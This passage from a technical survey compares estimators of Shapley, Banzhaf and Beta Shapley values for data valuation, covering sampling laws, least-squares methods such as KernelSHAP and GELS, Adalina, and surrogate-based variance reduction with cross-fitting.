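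The choice of size distribution matters less than one would expect from the rates. For the Shapley value with 200 players, D is 7.8 under Li and Yu's distribution, 9.6 if all sizes from 2 to n−2 are equally likely, and about 11.5 under stratified SVARM's distribution, which is roughly proportional to 1/min(s, n−s). D grows like log n under stratified SVARM's distribution but stays below π² under Li and Yu's. Kolpaczki and colleagues found in experiments that the uniform distribution did no worse than their own.

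D stays bounded under the general law for any semi-value whose inclusion probability has a bounded density. If the density never exceeds B, then

m_s ≤ B ∫₀¹ C(n−1, s) w^s (1−w)^(n−1−s) dw = B/n.

Putting this into D gives

D ≤ B² (Σ 1/√(s(n−s)))² < B²π²,

because the sum approximates the integral of 1/√(x(1−x)) from 0 to 1, which is π. The density of Beta(α, β) is bounded when α and β are both at least 1. One run therefore achieves O(n log n) for all these rules, including the Shapley value. The best rates that Li and Yu knew of in 2024 were O(n (log n)²) for the Shapley value and O(n (log n)³) for the Beta Shapley values with exactly one parameter equal to 1.

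A weighted Banzhaf value has no density, and the general law samples it inefficiently. Its weight falls on a band of coalition sizes whose width is of order √n, but the law spreads its draws over all n sizes, so only a fraction of order 1/√n lands in the band. With 200 players, the sizes from 78 to 121 carry nearly all the Banzhaf weight but get about 16% of the draws. D grows like 2√(πn), and the number of evaluations needed grows like n^1.5 log n. The tuned law draws mostly from the band, which lowers D to about 4, the same as for MSR, and the number of evaluations to O(n log n).

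| Rule, large n | D, general law | D, tuned law |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 35.6 | 15.4 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 259 | 53 |
| Banzhaf | 2√(πn) | 4 |

With 200 players, the constants matter as much as the rate. D for the Banzhaf value under the general law is about 45, far less than the 259 for Beta(16, 1) in large games, although Beta(16, 1) has the better rate.

### Break-even with sampling lift

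Suppose there are M evaluations in total. Sampling lift gives each player M/(2n) draws, so its variance is 2n·Var(Δ)/M. An estimator that reuses every evaluation has variance V/M, where V is its variance per draw. Reuse is better for a player if

V < 2n·Var(Δ).

For MSR, V is 2(V₁ + V₀), and Var(Δ) = V₁ + V₀ − 2Cov(U(S ∪ {i}), U(S)). Define r as 2Cov(U(S ∪ {i}), U(S)) / (V₁ + V₀). If V₁ and V₀ are equal, this is the correlation between the utility with the player and the utility without. The condition then becomes

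r < 1 − 1/n.

With 200 players, MSR has lower variance than sampling lift unless r is above 0.995. In the four-player game, r is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75, which is why sampling lift had lower variance. If sampling lift shares draws between players by swapping them, the threshold falls to 1 − 2/(n+1), or 0.990 with 200 players.

An additive game shows how badly reuse can do. Let each player j add a fixed amount c_j to every coalition. Every marginal contribution of i is c_i, so sampling lift is exact after one draw per player. For the Banzhaf value, MSR still has

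V = Σ_(j≠i) c_j²,

because the other players come and go at random and their contributions are noise in the estimate for i. With 200 equal players, reducing the standard error to 10% of the score takes 19,900 evaluations. Sampling lift needs 400 for an exact answer, or 201 with shared draws.

OFA is exact when all the c_j are equal, since the utility then depends only on coalition size. When they differ, coalitions of the same size can have different utilities, so OFA's estimates vary. If τ is the standard deviation of the c_j, OFA's variance per draw for the Shapley value is about π²nτ²/8 in large games. With 200 players, reaching a standard error of τ/10 takes more than 20,000 evaluations.

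At the opposite extreme, suppose the utilities of different coalitions vary independently with variance v, as if each trained model had its own random error. A difference of two utilities has variance 2v, so sampling lift has 2n·Var(Δ) = 4nv. MSR has V = 4v, which is smaller by the full factor of n.

Real utilities combine both. If every player adds c and each coalition also has its own error with variance v, MSR has V = (n−1)c² + 4v for the Banzhaf value, and it beats sampling lift when

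√v > c/2.

MSR has lower variance than sampling lift if the standard deviation √v of the erratic part of the utility is more than half a typical score τ, a condition that doesn't depend on the number of players. For the Shapley value, OFA has lower variance than sampling lift in large games if √v exceeds about 0.56τ. Suppose 200 training images add 0.001 each to the accuracy of a neural network, and the accuracy also varies by 0.005 from one coalition to the next for no systematic reason. MSR then has about 67 times less variance than sampling lift. Fixing the training seeds doesn't necessarily make U smooth, so this advantage can remain. For a nearly linear model with little erratic variation, sampling lift can be better at any number of players.

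Interactions between players have a similar effect to erratic variation. When coalitions are uniform, the variance of U splits into parts W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, where W₁ comes from the players' separate effects and W_k from interactions among k players. Adding up the variances over all players, MSR is better than sampling lift in large games if

W₁ < 3W₂ + 5W₃ + 7W₄ + …

When all interactions are pairwise, sampling lift does better only if the separate effects account for more than three quarters of the variance. They account for 85% in the four-player game.

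For the Banzhaf value, a small pilot can show whether reuse or sampling lift has the lower variance. A few hundred sampling lift draws already contain U(S) and U(S ∪ {i}) for random coalitions, which is enough to estimate V₁, V₀ and Var(Δ). The worst-case bounds can't replace this check. For the Shapley value with 200 players and δ = 0.05, they imply that OFA needs 59 times fewer evaluations than sampling lift. This figure is most misleading when each player changes the utility by a small, nearly constant amount, because sampling lift then has little variance, while reuse still has the variance caused by all the other players.

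## Estimating semi-values by least squares

Least squares removes much of the noise that the other players add to MSR's estimate for player i. It fits an additive function to U, with one number per player, and so adjusts each player's number for the other players present. If U is additive, an estimator that solves this fit on its own sample can be exact. Otherwise, its error comes from interactions among players, which an additive function cannot represent.

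### What an additive fit returns

Choose numbers v_1, …, v_n that minimise

Σ k_s [U(S) − U(∅) − Σ_(j in S) v_j]²,

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions of 1 to n−1 players and k_s is the weight for size s. At the minimum, the weighted errors of the coalitions that contain i sum to zero, and so do those of the coalitions that contain j. Subtract one equation from the other, and the coalitions that contain both players cancel. The remaining ones form pairs T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T leaves out both players and has size t. Within each pair the fitted values differ by v_i − v_j, so

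v_i − v_j = Σ k_(t+1) [U(T ∪ {i}) − U(T ∪ {j})] / Σ k_(t+1).

For a probabilistic value, collecting terms in the same way gives

φ_i − φ_j = Σ (p_t + p_(t+1)) [U(T ∪ {i}) − U(T ∪ {j})].

The weights p_t + p_(t+1) sum to 1 over all T. With k_s = p_(s−1) + p_s, the fit therefore returns the right difference between any two players' semi-values, but all n values can be shifted by the same constant. Li and Yu derived this result from work by Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo on a broader family of least-squares values.

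The common shift can be large. In the four-player game, the fit gives every player a score of 0.2615 with the Shapley weights (true score 0.1875), 0.2688 with the Banzhaf weights (true score 0.1688) and 0.3129 with the Beta(4, 1) weights (true score 0.2986). The shift makes the scores wrong but does not affect the ranking.

For the Shapley value, efficiency determines the common shift by requiring the v_j to sum to U(N) − U(∅). This constraint adds the same term to every player's equation, so the differences between the values stay correct. The weight k_s is then proportional to 1/C(n−2, s−1). Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution to this constrained least-squares problem is the Shapley value, and Lundberg and Lee built the KernelSHAP estimator on this result in 2017.

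Least squares gives the Banzhaf value when all 2^n coalitions have equal weight and the constant is fitted rather than fixed at U(∅). Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, write this as a regression of U(S) on one variable per player, equal to +1/2 if the player is in S and −1/2 otherwise. These variables are uncorrelated over the full set of coalitions, so each player's coefficient is the mean of U over coalitions with the player minus the mean over those without, which is the Banzhaf value. Each variable also averages zero over the full set, so leaving out the constant can change the coefficients only when the regression uses a sample of coalitions.

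### KernelSHAP and its unbiased form

KernelSHAP draws coalition sizes with probability proportional to 1/(s(n−s)), evaluates U on the drawn coalitions, and solves the constrained least-squares problem on that sample. The solution has the form M⁻¹b, where the matrix M depends only on which players appear together and the vector b also depends on the utilities. KernelSHAP computes both from the sample, so its estimate multiplies the inverse of a random matrix by a random vector, which makes its bias hard to analyse.

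Covert and Lee avoided this problem by using the exact M, which has a simple formula, and estimating only b. In the form that Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derive, their unbiased KernelSHAP draws size s with probability q_s and records

(U(S) − λs) / (s q_s) for each member of S, and −(U(S) − λs) / ((n−s) q_s) for each other player.

The estimate is the average of these records plus [U(N) − U(∅)]/n. The records of each coalition sum to zero, so the scores always have the correct total, U(N) − U(∅). Any value of λ gives the same expected scores, and [U(N) − U(∅)]/n is a common choice.

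Using the exact matrix removes the bias, but the estimator generally no longer recovers additive utilities exactly. If U is additive with contributions c, the sampled vector b equals the sampled M times c, whatever coalitions the program drew. KernelSHAP therefore recovers c exactly once the sample determines a unique solution. The unbiased form multiplies the same b by the inverse of the exact M, which differs slightly from the sampled M, so errors remain unless λs matches the utility of every coalition. The usual λ meets this condition when 200 players contribute equally and U(∅) = 0, but not when their contributions differ.

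The sampling law also affects the bound on evaluations for the unbiased form. For bounded utilities and fixed ε and δ, Li and colleagues prove that O(n log n) evaluations suffice with KernelSHAP's original law or with equal probability for every size, and that O(n) suffice with the OFA law, which makes q_s proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)).

### Finding the shift with a player who contributes nothing

For most semi-values, the sum of the scores is unknown, so efficiency can't determine the shift. The Generic Estimator based on Least Squares (GELS), by Li and Yu, adds a null player 0, who never changes the utility. This player's true score is zero, so its fitted number equals the shift. Subtracting that number from the other players' fitted numbers gives their scores.

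The enlarged game needs weights that leave the original scores unchanged. By the consistency condition, its weight k_s is simply p_(s−1) from the original game. GELS then works as follows:

1. Draw a size s from 1 to n with probability proportional to C(n+1, s) p_(s−1).
2. Draw a coalition S of that size from the n+1 players.
3. Remove player 0 if present, and evaluate U on the rest.
4. Add the result to the running average r_j of every member j of S, including player 0.
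5. After T draws, return φ̂_i = c (r_i − r_0), where c = Σ C(n, s) p_s over s from 0 to n−1.

We can check this result. Coalitions with both i and 0 contribute equally to the two expected averages and cancel. Those with i but not 0 supply the terms p_s U(S ∪ {i}), and those with 0 but not i supply p_s U(S), so the difference between the averages is φ_i.

GELS is derived from a regression but doesn't solve one on the sampled data. Like unbiased KernelSHAP, it uses the known form of the exact solution, so it isn't exact for additive games. Solving the sampled regression with the null player included would give exact values for those games.

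For utilities between −u and u, Li and Yu prove that

(18nu²Z²/ε²) log(10n/δ)

evaluations suffice when ε is small, where Z = Σ C(n+1, s) p_(s−1) over s from 1 to n. A draw helps to separate i from player 0 only if it contains exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2/Z. For semi-values,

Z = Σ E[w^k + (1−w)^k],

with k running from 0 to n−1 and w drawn from μ.

| Rule | Z, 200 players | Z² | Evaluations, fixed ε and δ |
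|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 4.0 | 16 | O(n log n) |
| Beta(2, 2) | 5.9 | 35 | O(n log n) |
| Shapley | 11.8 | 138 | O(n (log n)³) |
| Beta(4, 1) | 17.6 | 309 | O(n (log n)³) |

All Beta Shapley values with α and β above 1 have the n log n rate. If the smaller parameter is exactly 1, Z grows like log n. If the smaller parameter is a < 1, the bound becomes O(n^(3−2a) log n), which is no better than the bound for sampling lift when a ≤ 1/2.

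The null player also adds error, because any noise in r_0 enters all n scores with the same sign. This shared error can dominate the total squared error without changing the ranking. Li and Yu offer two variants that avoid it by dropping the null player. GELS-Shapley uses efficiency to set the level of the scores. GELS-R estimates only the ranking, with coalition sizes drawn in proportion to C(n, s)(p_(s−1) + p_s). Its O(n log n) bound for the Shapley value isn't comparable with those in the table, because GELS-R estimates the scores divided by about log n, so the same ε allows a larger error in the scores themselves.

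### The average marginal effect

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, use a regression without constraints or a null player. Their target, the average marginal effect (AME), is a semi-value, although the name also refers to the estimator. For each sample, draw w from μ, include each player independently with probability w, and evaluate U(S). Then set

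X_i = 1/w if i is in S, and X_i = −1/(1−w) if not,

and regress U(S) on X_1, …, X_n.

For a given w, the mean of X_i is w × 1/w − (1−w) × 1/(1−w) = 0. The players join independently, so the variables are uncorrelated with each other, and each coefficient is E[X_i U] / E[X_i²]. The numerator is the score, because

E[X_i U | w] = E[U | w, i in S] − E[U | w, i not in S],

which is player i's expected marginal contribution at that w. Averaging over μ gives φ_i. For the denominator,

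E[X_i² | w] = 1/w + 1/(1−w) = 1/(w(1−w)).

The coefficient is therefore φ_i / v, where v is the mean of 1/(w(1−w)) under μ. Multiplying it by v gives the score φ_i, provided v is finite.

For Beta(α, β), the integral is finite only if α and β are both above 1, and then

v = (α+β−1)(α+β−2) / ((α−1)(β−1)).

Beta(2, 2) satisfies the condition, with v = 6, because its density 6w(1−w) cancels the denominator. The Shapley value fails because the integral of 1/(w(1−w)) is infinite at both ends. Beta(4, 1) also fails, but only near 0, where the integral of 4(1−w)²/w is infinite. Every weighted Banzhaf value satisfies the condition, and the Banzhaf value has v = 4.

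When v is infinite, the true regression coefficients are all zero, whatever the scores. In a finite sample, a few draws with w close to 0 or 1 produce very large values of X_i and dominate the fit. The corresponding quantity in GELS, Z, approaches v as n grows, because the powers of w and 1−w sum to 1/(1−w) + 1/w. With a finite number of players, the sum stops after n terms, so Z stays finite.

Lin and colleagues handle the Shapley value by drawing w uniformly from ε to 1−ε, where ε is now a cut-off. With ε = 0.01, v is 9.4, and the target in the four-player game changes from 0.1875 to 0.1868. For utilities between 0 and 1 that never fall when a player joins, they bound the Euclidean distance between the scores with the cut-off and the exact Shapley values by 4ε + 2√(2ε). At ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.32, which is far too loose to be useful when scores are small. Reducing it to 0.01 requires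 ε of about 0.000012. This raises v only to 23, but X_i can then reach 80,000.

Published descriptions scale the variables differently. Lin and colleagues' pseudocode uses X_i as above and returns the raw coefficients, which must be multiplied by v to get the scores. Their proof divides X_i by √v, which makes the coefficients φ_i/√v. Li and Yu divide X_i by v, so the coefficients are the scores.

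Ordinary regression needs at least as many samples as players. Lin and colleagues instead use LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero. If only k of the n players have non-zero scores and the X_i are bounded, O(k log n) evaluations suffice for a fixed error. LASSO therefore suits a search for a few harmful training examples, but when thousands of players each contribute a little, it may set many real contributions to zero.

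AME isn't exact for additive games either when w varies. An additive utility changes by w(1−w)c_i for each unit of X_i at a given w, so the slope depends on w and no single coefficient fits every draw. Fixing w removes the problem if the regression includes a constant.

### Kernel Banzhaf and the effect of interactions

Kernel Banzhaf draws coalitions uniformly, adds the complement of each, and solves the regression with the ±1/2 variables on that sample. The complements make the published algorithm much better because its regression has no constant term. Without them, the average level of U would count as error. Each variable has opposite signs for S and Sᶜ, so any constant in U cancels and only U(S) − U(Sᶜ) affects the fit. A version without pairs should include a constant term.

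Pairing also cancels every interaction among an even number of players, if we measure interactions with the ±1/2 variables. An interaction between two players is a multiple of the product of their variables, and this product doesn't change when both variables change sign. Kernel Banzhaf is therefore exact for any game with at most pairwise interactions, once the sample contains n linearly independent pairs. KernelSHAP with complements is also exact for these games, given enough independent pairs.

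For other games, the variance of U shows how much error remains. As before, W₁ is the part of that variance from separate effects, and W_k is the part from interactions among k players. The table gives the variance of the Banzhaf estimates, summed over players and multiplied by the number of evaluations M, when M is much larger than n. Its last column gives the corresponding figure for a single player in the four-player game.

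| Estimator | Total variance × M | One player, four-player game |
|---|---|---|
| MSR | 4n(W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …) − 4W₁ | 0.106 |
| Sampling lift | 4n(4W₂ + 6W₃ + 8W₄ + …) | 0.085 |
| Regression with a constant | 4n(W₂ + W₃ + W₄ + …) | 0.020 |
| Regression on complement pairs | 8n(W₃ + W₅ + …) | 0.0028 |

Regression removes W₁, the weakness of MSR, and still uses every evaluation for all players. Given enough evaluations, its total variance is at most a quarter of sampling lift's for any utility with interactions, or at most half if sampling lift shares its draws by swapping players. Pairing improves on regression with a constant term when the even-order interactions outweigh the odd-order interactions among three or more players.

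The two regression formulas understate the variance when M is only a few times n, because fitting n coefficients uses up part of the sample. For regression with a constant, this raises the variance by a factor of roughly M/(M−n), so 400 evaluations for 200 players give about twice the variance in the table. With complement pairs, M evaluations give only M/2 independent differences, so the factor is roughly M/(M−2n), and the same 200 players need 800 evaluations to reach twice the variance in the table. With too few evaluations to determine all n coefficients, the regression has no unique solution without a penalty such as LASSO's. Solving the regression takes on the order of Mn² arithmetic operations, which is minor compared with training 400 neural networks but may not be minor when the model is fast and has thousands of features.

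Liu and colleagues prove that O(n log(n/δ) + n/(δε)) evaluations give

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖²

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is the squared error of the exact fit divided by the sum of its squared fitted values. Unlike the bounds for sampling lift and MSR, this one doesn't involve the largest utility directly. Liu and colleagues treat γ as a measure of how far U is from additive, but without a constant term it also includes the average level of U. An additive game with n equal players and U(∅) = 0 has γ = n, although the paired estimator is exact for it. In the four-player game γ is 10.7. It would be 0.18 with a constant in the fit, and 0.012 if it counted only the part that survives pairing. The median γ of about 100 that Liu and colleagues report therefore reveals little about interactions.

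For an additive game, MSR with 20n evaluations should have a squared error of about 1/20 (0.05) of the squared length of the scores. In their MSR results on eight datasets with boosted trees of depth four, the median was between 0.037 and 0.055. So these utilities were evidently close to additive, which is the most favourable case for regression.

Liu and colleagues extend the method to other probabilistic values by replacing +1/2 with p_(s−1)/a and −1/2 with −p_s/a, where a is a known constant. If x_i are the exact coefficients, the scores are

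φ_i = x_i + b Σ x_j,

where b is zero for the Banzhaf value and positive when p_s varies with size. The common shift is back: any error in the sum of the coefficients enters every score, multiplied by b. Their bound on the squared error grows by a factor of (1 + nb)³, which is about 7.6 million for the Shapley value with 200 players. The actual error need not be that bad, but Liu and colleagues report that early experiments also suggested a loss of accuracy.

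The extension is also not exact for all additive games. Replacing player j with player i in a coalition of size s changes an additive utility by c_i − c_j, whatever the size, but changes the fitted value by an amount proportional to p_(s−1) + p_s. With more than two players, the fit can't match the utility at every size unless that sum is the same for every s.

### Adalina

Storing the matrix for a regression takes memory of order n², as does storing OFA's averages by size. Adalina, short for adaptive linear approximation, stores about 2n numbers, which for 200 players means 401, compared with 78,800 for OFA. It uses the inverse-probability form instead of the sampled regression, but it estimates the best constant to subtract from U as it runs.

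For a coalition S of size s, let z_S be the vector with entries

n m_(s−1) / (s q_s) for members, and −n m_s / ((n−s) q_s) for other players.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set q_s proportional to √(m_(s−1)²/s + m_s²/(n−s)) for sizes 1 to n−1, the law of OFA-S.
2. Draw a size s, then a coalition S of that size, and evaluate U(S).
3. Update the running means of U(S) z_S, of z_S and of U(S). Call the last one g.
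4. After T draws, return the mean of U(S) z_S minus g times the mean of z_S, and add m_(n−1)[U(N) − g] − m_0[U(∅) − g] to every score.

Under this law, all the vectors z_S have the same squared length, nD*, where D* is the smallest possible value of D. For a rule with m_0 = m_(n−1), such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, subtracting a fixed constant g gives a total squared error of

(nD* E[(U(S) − g)²] − K) / T,

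where K doesn't depend on g. The best constant is therefore the mean of U under the same law that the algorithm already uses, and the running mean estimates it at no extra cost. Li and colleagues prove that using this estimate adds at most 6nD*u²/(T(T−1)) to the error, for utilities between −u and u. This term shrinks with the square of T. For rules with m_0 ≠ m_(n−1), a variant called Adalina-All also draws the empty and full coalitions, which extends the guarantee to every semi-value.

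For ε up to 2u, Adalina needs at most

(36nD*u²/ε²) log(4/δ)

evaluations for an (ε, δ)-approximation. This is O(n) for the Beta Shapley values with α and β at least 1 and for weighted Banzhaf values, without the factor log n in earlier bounds. That factor came from the union bound over players. Li and colleagues instead apply a concentration inequality to the whole error vector, and the number of players doesn't appear in it.

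Despite its better rate, the bound can be larger than OFA's in practice. For the Shapley value with 200 players and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.8 times OFA's, because its constant is 36 and OFA's is 4. If g is fixed in advance at zero, 4 log(2/δ) replaces 36 log(4/δ), and the bound is about a quarter of OFA's. Subtracting the running mean usually reduces the actual error, but it makes the bound larger because the proof has to allow for the uncertainty in g.

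Adding complements to Adalina directly would undo its adaptive step for rules with symmetric weights, because z_S and the vector for the complement cancel, leaving g with no effect. Li and colleagues recommend running Adalina on [U(S) − U(Sᶜ)]/2 instead, which has the same scores under such rules. Unlike in regression, pairing can then increase the error even when U is additive, because the separate effects remain after the subtraction and there are only half as many independent draws.

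For the Shapley value, Li and colleagues found that unbiased KernelSHAP can be much more accurate than Adalina. A likely reason is that utilities often rise with coalition size, so subtracting λs removes more variation than subtracting a constant. Li and colleagues also prove that any function of size can replace λs without changing the expected Shapley scores. In the four-player game, using U itself as the function would make the error zero. For other semi-values, subtracting a function of size changes the expected scores by an amount that the program can compute and add back.

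## Fitting a model of the utility to reduce variance

Adalina subtracts a constant from the utility before averaging, and unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts a multiple of the coalition size. Both can do this because the exact scores of the subtracted function are easy to compute. Any other function of the coalition, including one learned from the utilities observed so far, also works if its exact scores are quick to compute. Such a function is a surrogate for U, and the better it fits, the less is left to estimate by sampling.

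### Sampling only the remainder

Probabilistic values are linear, so for any surrogate h

φ_i(U) = φ_i(h) + φ_i(U − h).

The first term needs no utility evaluations. Applying the inverse-probability estimator to the second gives

φ̂_i = φ_i(h) + (1/T) Σ ρ_i(S_t) [U(S_t) − h(S_t)] / q(S_t),

where the sum runs over T coalitions drawn from q. If h doesn't depend on these draws, the estimate is unbiased however bad h is, because whatever the first term gets wrong, the second term puts right on average. One draw has variance

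Σ ρ_i(S)² [U(S) − h(S)]² / q(S) − φ_i(U − h)².

This is the earlier formula with squared residuals in place of squared utilities.

To estimate the Banzhaf value in the four-player game, we sample all 16 coalitions with equal probability, so the multiplier ρ_i(S)/q(S) is 2 or −2. The best additive fit with a constant is h(S) = 0.209 + 0.169s. Its residuals at sizes 0 to 4 are −0.209, 0.022, 0.053, −0.016 and −0.134. Using h as a surrogate reduces the variance from 1.302 to 0.0204, so the same accuracy takes 64 times fewer evaluations.

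| Surrogate h(S) | Variance of one draw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.302 |
| 0.1875s | 0.140 |
| 0.547, the average utility | 0.106 |
| 0.209 + 0.169s | 0.0204 |
| Best quadratic in s | 0.0014 |
| Best combination of 1, s, s² and log(1+s) | 0.00001 |

The line 0.1875s passes through the utilities of the empty and full coalitions, but it performs worse than a constant because it misses the other 14 coalitions by 0.14 to 0.23. Functions of coalition size take little computation to add, because a function g(s) gives every player the same score, Σ m_s [g(s+1) − g(s)]. The last two rows make them look better than they would in general, though, because utility in this game depends only on size.

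Some estimators skip the correction and return the surrogate's own scores. *ShaplEIG* (2026) requires that such estimators can extract these scores efficiently and that their estimates converge to the true scores once they have evaluated all 2^n coalitions. Estimators that use the correction need to meet only the first requirement.

### Regression MSR

Witter and colleagues turned this formula into an estimator called Regression MSR. In the October 2026 version of their paper, it works as follows:

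1. Draw T coalitions from q and evaluate U on each.
2. Split them at random into k equal folds.
3. For each fold, train a surrogate on the coalitions in the other k−1 folds. Its inputs are n indicators, one per player, equal to 1 if the player is present and 0 if not. Its target is U(S).
4. Compute that surrogate's exact scores, and add the average of ρ_i(S)[U(S) − h(S)]/q(S) over the held-out fold.
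5. Average the k estimates for each player.

Statisticians call this rotation of training and held-out samples cross-fitting. Linear MSR uses an additive surrogate, and Tree MSR uses boosted decision trees from the XGBoost library. Both use k = 10.

The scores of an additive surrogate are just its coefficients, whatever the size weights, because the weights sum to 1. Trees take more work. Consider a leaf with value ℓ whose path requires a particular players to be present and b others to be absent. For a semi-value, a required player changes the output of this path only if the other a−1 have joined and the b have stayed out. The leaf therefore adds

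ℓ E[w^(a−1) (1−w)^b]

to the score of each required player and −ℓ E[w^a (1−w)^(b−1)] to that of each excluded player, with w drawn from μ. Players whom the path never tests get nothing. For the Banzhaf value, the two amounts are ±ℓ/2^(a+b−1). Summing over all leaves and trees gives the exact scores without visiting the 2^n coalitions.

Earlier algorithms for Shapley and Banzhaf values also ignored the untested players. This is valid under the consistency condition but can fail for probabilistic values that are not semi-values. TreeProb, the algorithm by Witter and colleagues, avoids the problem by summing the actual weights p_s over coalition sizes.

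Unless it builds on an existing regression method, Regression MSR draws each coalition with probability proportional to

√(s p_(s−1)² + (n−s) p_s²),

which is the law of OFA-S. The reason lies in the total error. For a fixed surrogate, the expected squared error over all players is at most R(h)/T, where

R(h) = Σ [U(S) − h(S)]² [s p_(s−1)² + (n−s) p_s²] / q(S).

Under this law, R(h) equals nD* times the mean squared residual of the sampled coalitions. Ordinary least-squares training, which standard software does, therefore minimises the error bound itself. Li and colleagues later proved that only this law minimises their bound on the query count.

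The typical error of a score is thus about √(D*/T) times the surrogate's root mean square error. For the Shapley value with 200 players and 8,000 evaluations, that factor is about 0.033. If accuracies are around 0.6, the estimate without a surrogate has an error of about 0.02 per player, which is too large to estimate scores near 0.001. A surrogate that predicts accuracy to within 0.01 reduces the error to about 0.0003.

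For the cross-fitted version, Witter and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ k² R_max / (Tδ),

where R_max is the largest R(h) among the k surrogates. With ten folds, the factor k² is 100, which is very pessimistic. It arises because the proof bounds each fold separately and then adds up the failure probabilities. Since the squared error of an average is at most the average of the squared errors, one factor of k can go at once if the average R(h) replaces the largest. If the folds all produced the same surrogate, the other would go too.

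### Why the correction needs fresh coalitions

Training one surrogate on all T coalitions and computing the correction from the same coalitions (the case k = 1) gives a biased estimate if the surrogate fits its training data closely. Its residuals are smaller on the coalitions it was trained on than on others, so the correction is too small and the estimate stays too close to φ_i(h).

The bias is easy to calculate for an extreme surrogate h that returns the observed utility for every coalition in the sample and 0.5 for all others. Every residual in the sample is then zero, so the correction is zero too. For the Banzhaf value with uniform draws, the expected estimate is the true score times the probability that a given coalition is in the sample. After 16 draws in the four-player game, that probability is 64%, so a score of 0.169 is estimated as 0.109 on average. With 200 players, the average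 estimate would be practically zero for every player. Computing the correction on held-out coalitions avoids this bias, because their residuals measure h's error outside its training set.

Boosted trees lie between this table and an additive fit. In Witter and colleagues' experiments, cross-fitting was more accurate for trees in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and weights, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. Training ten models took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long, which hardly matters if each evaluation of U requires training a neural network. For additive surrogates, cross-fitting was more accurate in only 53 of the 112 combinations.

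The additive result has a neat explanation for the Shapley value. Because s p_(s−1) = (n−s) p_s, the signed weight can be written as

ρ_i(S) = (p_(s−1) + p_s)(x_i − s/n),

with x_i equal to 1 if i is in S and 0 otherwise. At the minimum of KernelSHAP's constrained regression, the weighted sum of the residuals times (x_i − s/n) is zero for every player. This sum is the correction. Reusing the training sample therefore adds exactly nothing, and the estimate is that of Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that draws every size from 1 to n−1 equally often. The small bias of least squares is still there, but cross-fitting may cost as much accuracy as it gains by removing it.

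Cross-fitting comes from semiparametric statistics. *Cross-Fitting and Fast Remainder Rates for Semiparametric Estimation* (2018) considers a harder problem, in which both the surrogate and the weight on its residuals are unknown functions, and allows a separate subsample for fitting each. When coalitions are sampled from a chosen distribution q, the weights ρ_i(S)/q(S) are known exactly, so a poor surrogate increases the variance but adds no bias.

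*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a single split instead of rotating folds. It fits a linear or quadratic surrogate on at most 20% of the evaluations and computes the correction from the rest. This also keeps the fitting and correction samples separate and requires only one fit, but each evaluation is used in only one of the two steps.

When the sampled coalitions are all distinct, the surrogate is never trained on a held-out coalition, so held-out residuals tend to be larger than the average over all coalitions. Treating them as typical biases the estimate again. For fewer than 50 players, Witter and colleagues' program counts each training residual once and uses the held-out residuals to represent only the coalitions outside the training set. Suppose it draws four of the six pairs in a four-player game, trains on three and holds out one. The held-out residual then counts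 three times, once for itself and once for each of the two pairs that were not drawn.

### An error formula that most estimators share

Explicit surrogates look like a new kind of estimator, but several of the older ones behave as if they had one. For a large enough sample, their error for player i is approximately the average over the draws of

ρ_i(S)[U(S) − h(S)]/q(S) − φ_i(U − h)

for some function h that depends on the method. The leading part of the mean squared error is therefore

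Var(ρ_i(S)[U(S) − h(S)]/q(S)) / T.

In MSR, h arises because the estimate is a difference of two sample means. Let A be the true mean utility of coalitions with player i, and B the true mean utility of coalitions without i. The error is then the mean of U − A over the sampled coalitions with i, minus the mean of U − B over those without. Each group holds about T/2 coalitions, so the error is close to the average over all T coalitions of 2(U − A) for those with i and −2(U − B) for the others, which is the general formula with h equal to A for coalitions with i and B for the others.

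Regression gives an error of the same form. In the Banzhaf regression with a constant and one variable of ±1/2 per player, the error of player i's coefficient is approximately the average of four times player i's variable times the residual of the exact fit. Four times that variable is ±2, which equals ρ_i(S)/q(S). The only approximation is replacing the sampled second-moment matrix of the variables with the exact one.

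| Estimator | Implicit or explicit surrogate |
|---|---|
| Inverse-probability | 0 |
| SHAP-IQ | U(∅) |
| Adalina | Mean utility under its sampling law |
| MSR | Mean utility with player i, and mean without |
| OFA, stratified SVARM | The same two means at each coalition size |
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | The exact weighted additive fit |
| Regression MSR | A function learned from the sample |

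The formula also shows when a regression uses a good surrogate. To minimize the sum of the players' variances, the regression should weight each coalition's squared residual by [s p_(s−1)² + (n−s) p_s²]/q(S). For the Shapley value, this weight is proportional to the one in KernelSHAP's regression only if all coalition sizes are equally likely. Leverage SHAP, which samples sizes this way, therefore fits the best additive surrogate for its sampling law, given the constraints on the empty and full coalitions. KernelSHAP with its original law does not, because that law makes very small and very large coalitions more likely.

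The calculations behind EASE, an estimator described below, show that a number of draws of order n (log n)² is enough for the approximation to hold for Leverage SHAP, compared with n (log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP. The difference comes from leverage, a measure of how strongly the fit reacts to a single observation. Every coalition has leverage n−1 under Leverage SHAP's law, whereas the middle-sized coalitions that KernelSHAP rarely draws have leverage of order n log n under its law. Both results assume that the leading variance term, summed over players, grows in proportion to n. If the surrogate is almost perfect, this term nearly vanishes and the neglected remainder can dominate.

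For OFA, the n log n rate applies to only part of the remainder. The rarest groups have a probability of order 1/n^1.5, so in a large game n log n draws leave many of them empty. Unless the program fills in these groups, the error they cause becomes small only after about n^1.5 log n draws.

### The best law for a fixed surrogate

For a fixed h, the term φ_i(U − h)² doesn't depend on the sampling law. Minimising the total variance therefore means minimising R(h). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

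R(h) ≥ (Σ |U(S) − h(S)| √(s p_(s−1)² + (n−s) p_s²))²,

with equality when q(S) is proportional to the term in the sum. The best law draws a coalition often if it has a large weight in the scores and the surrogate predicts it badly.

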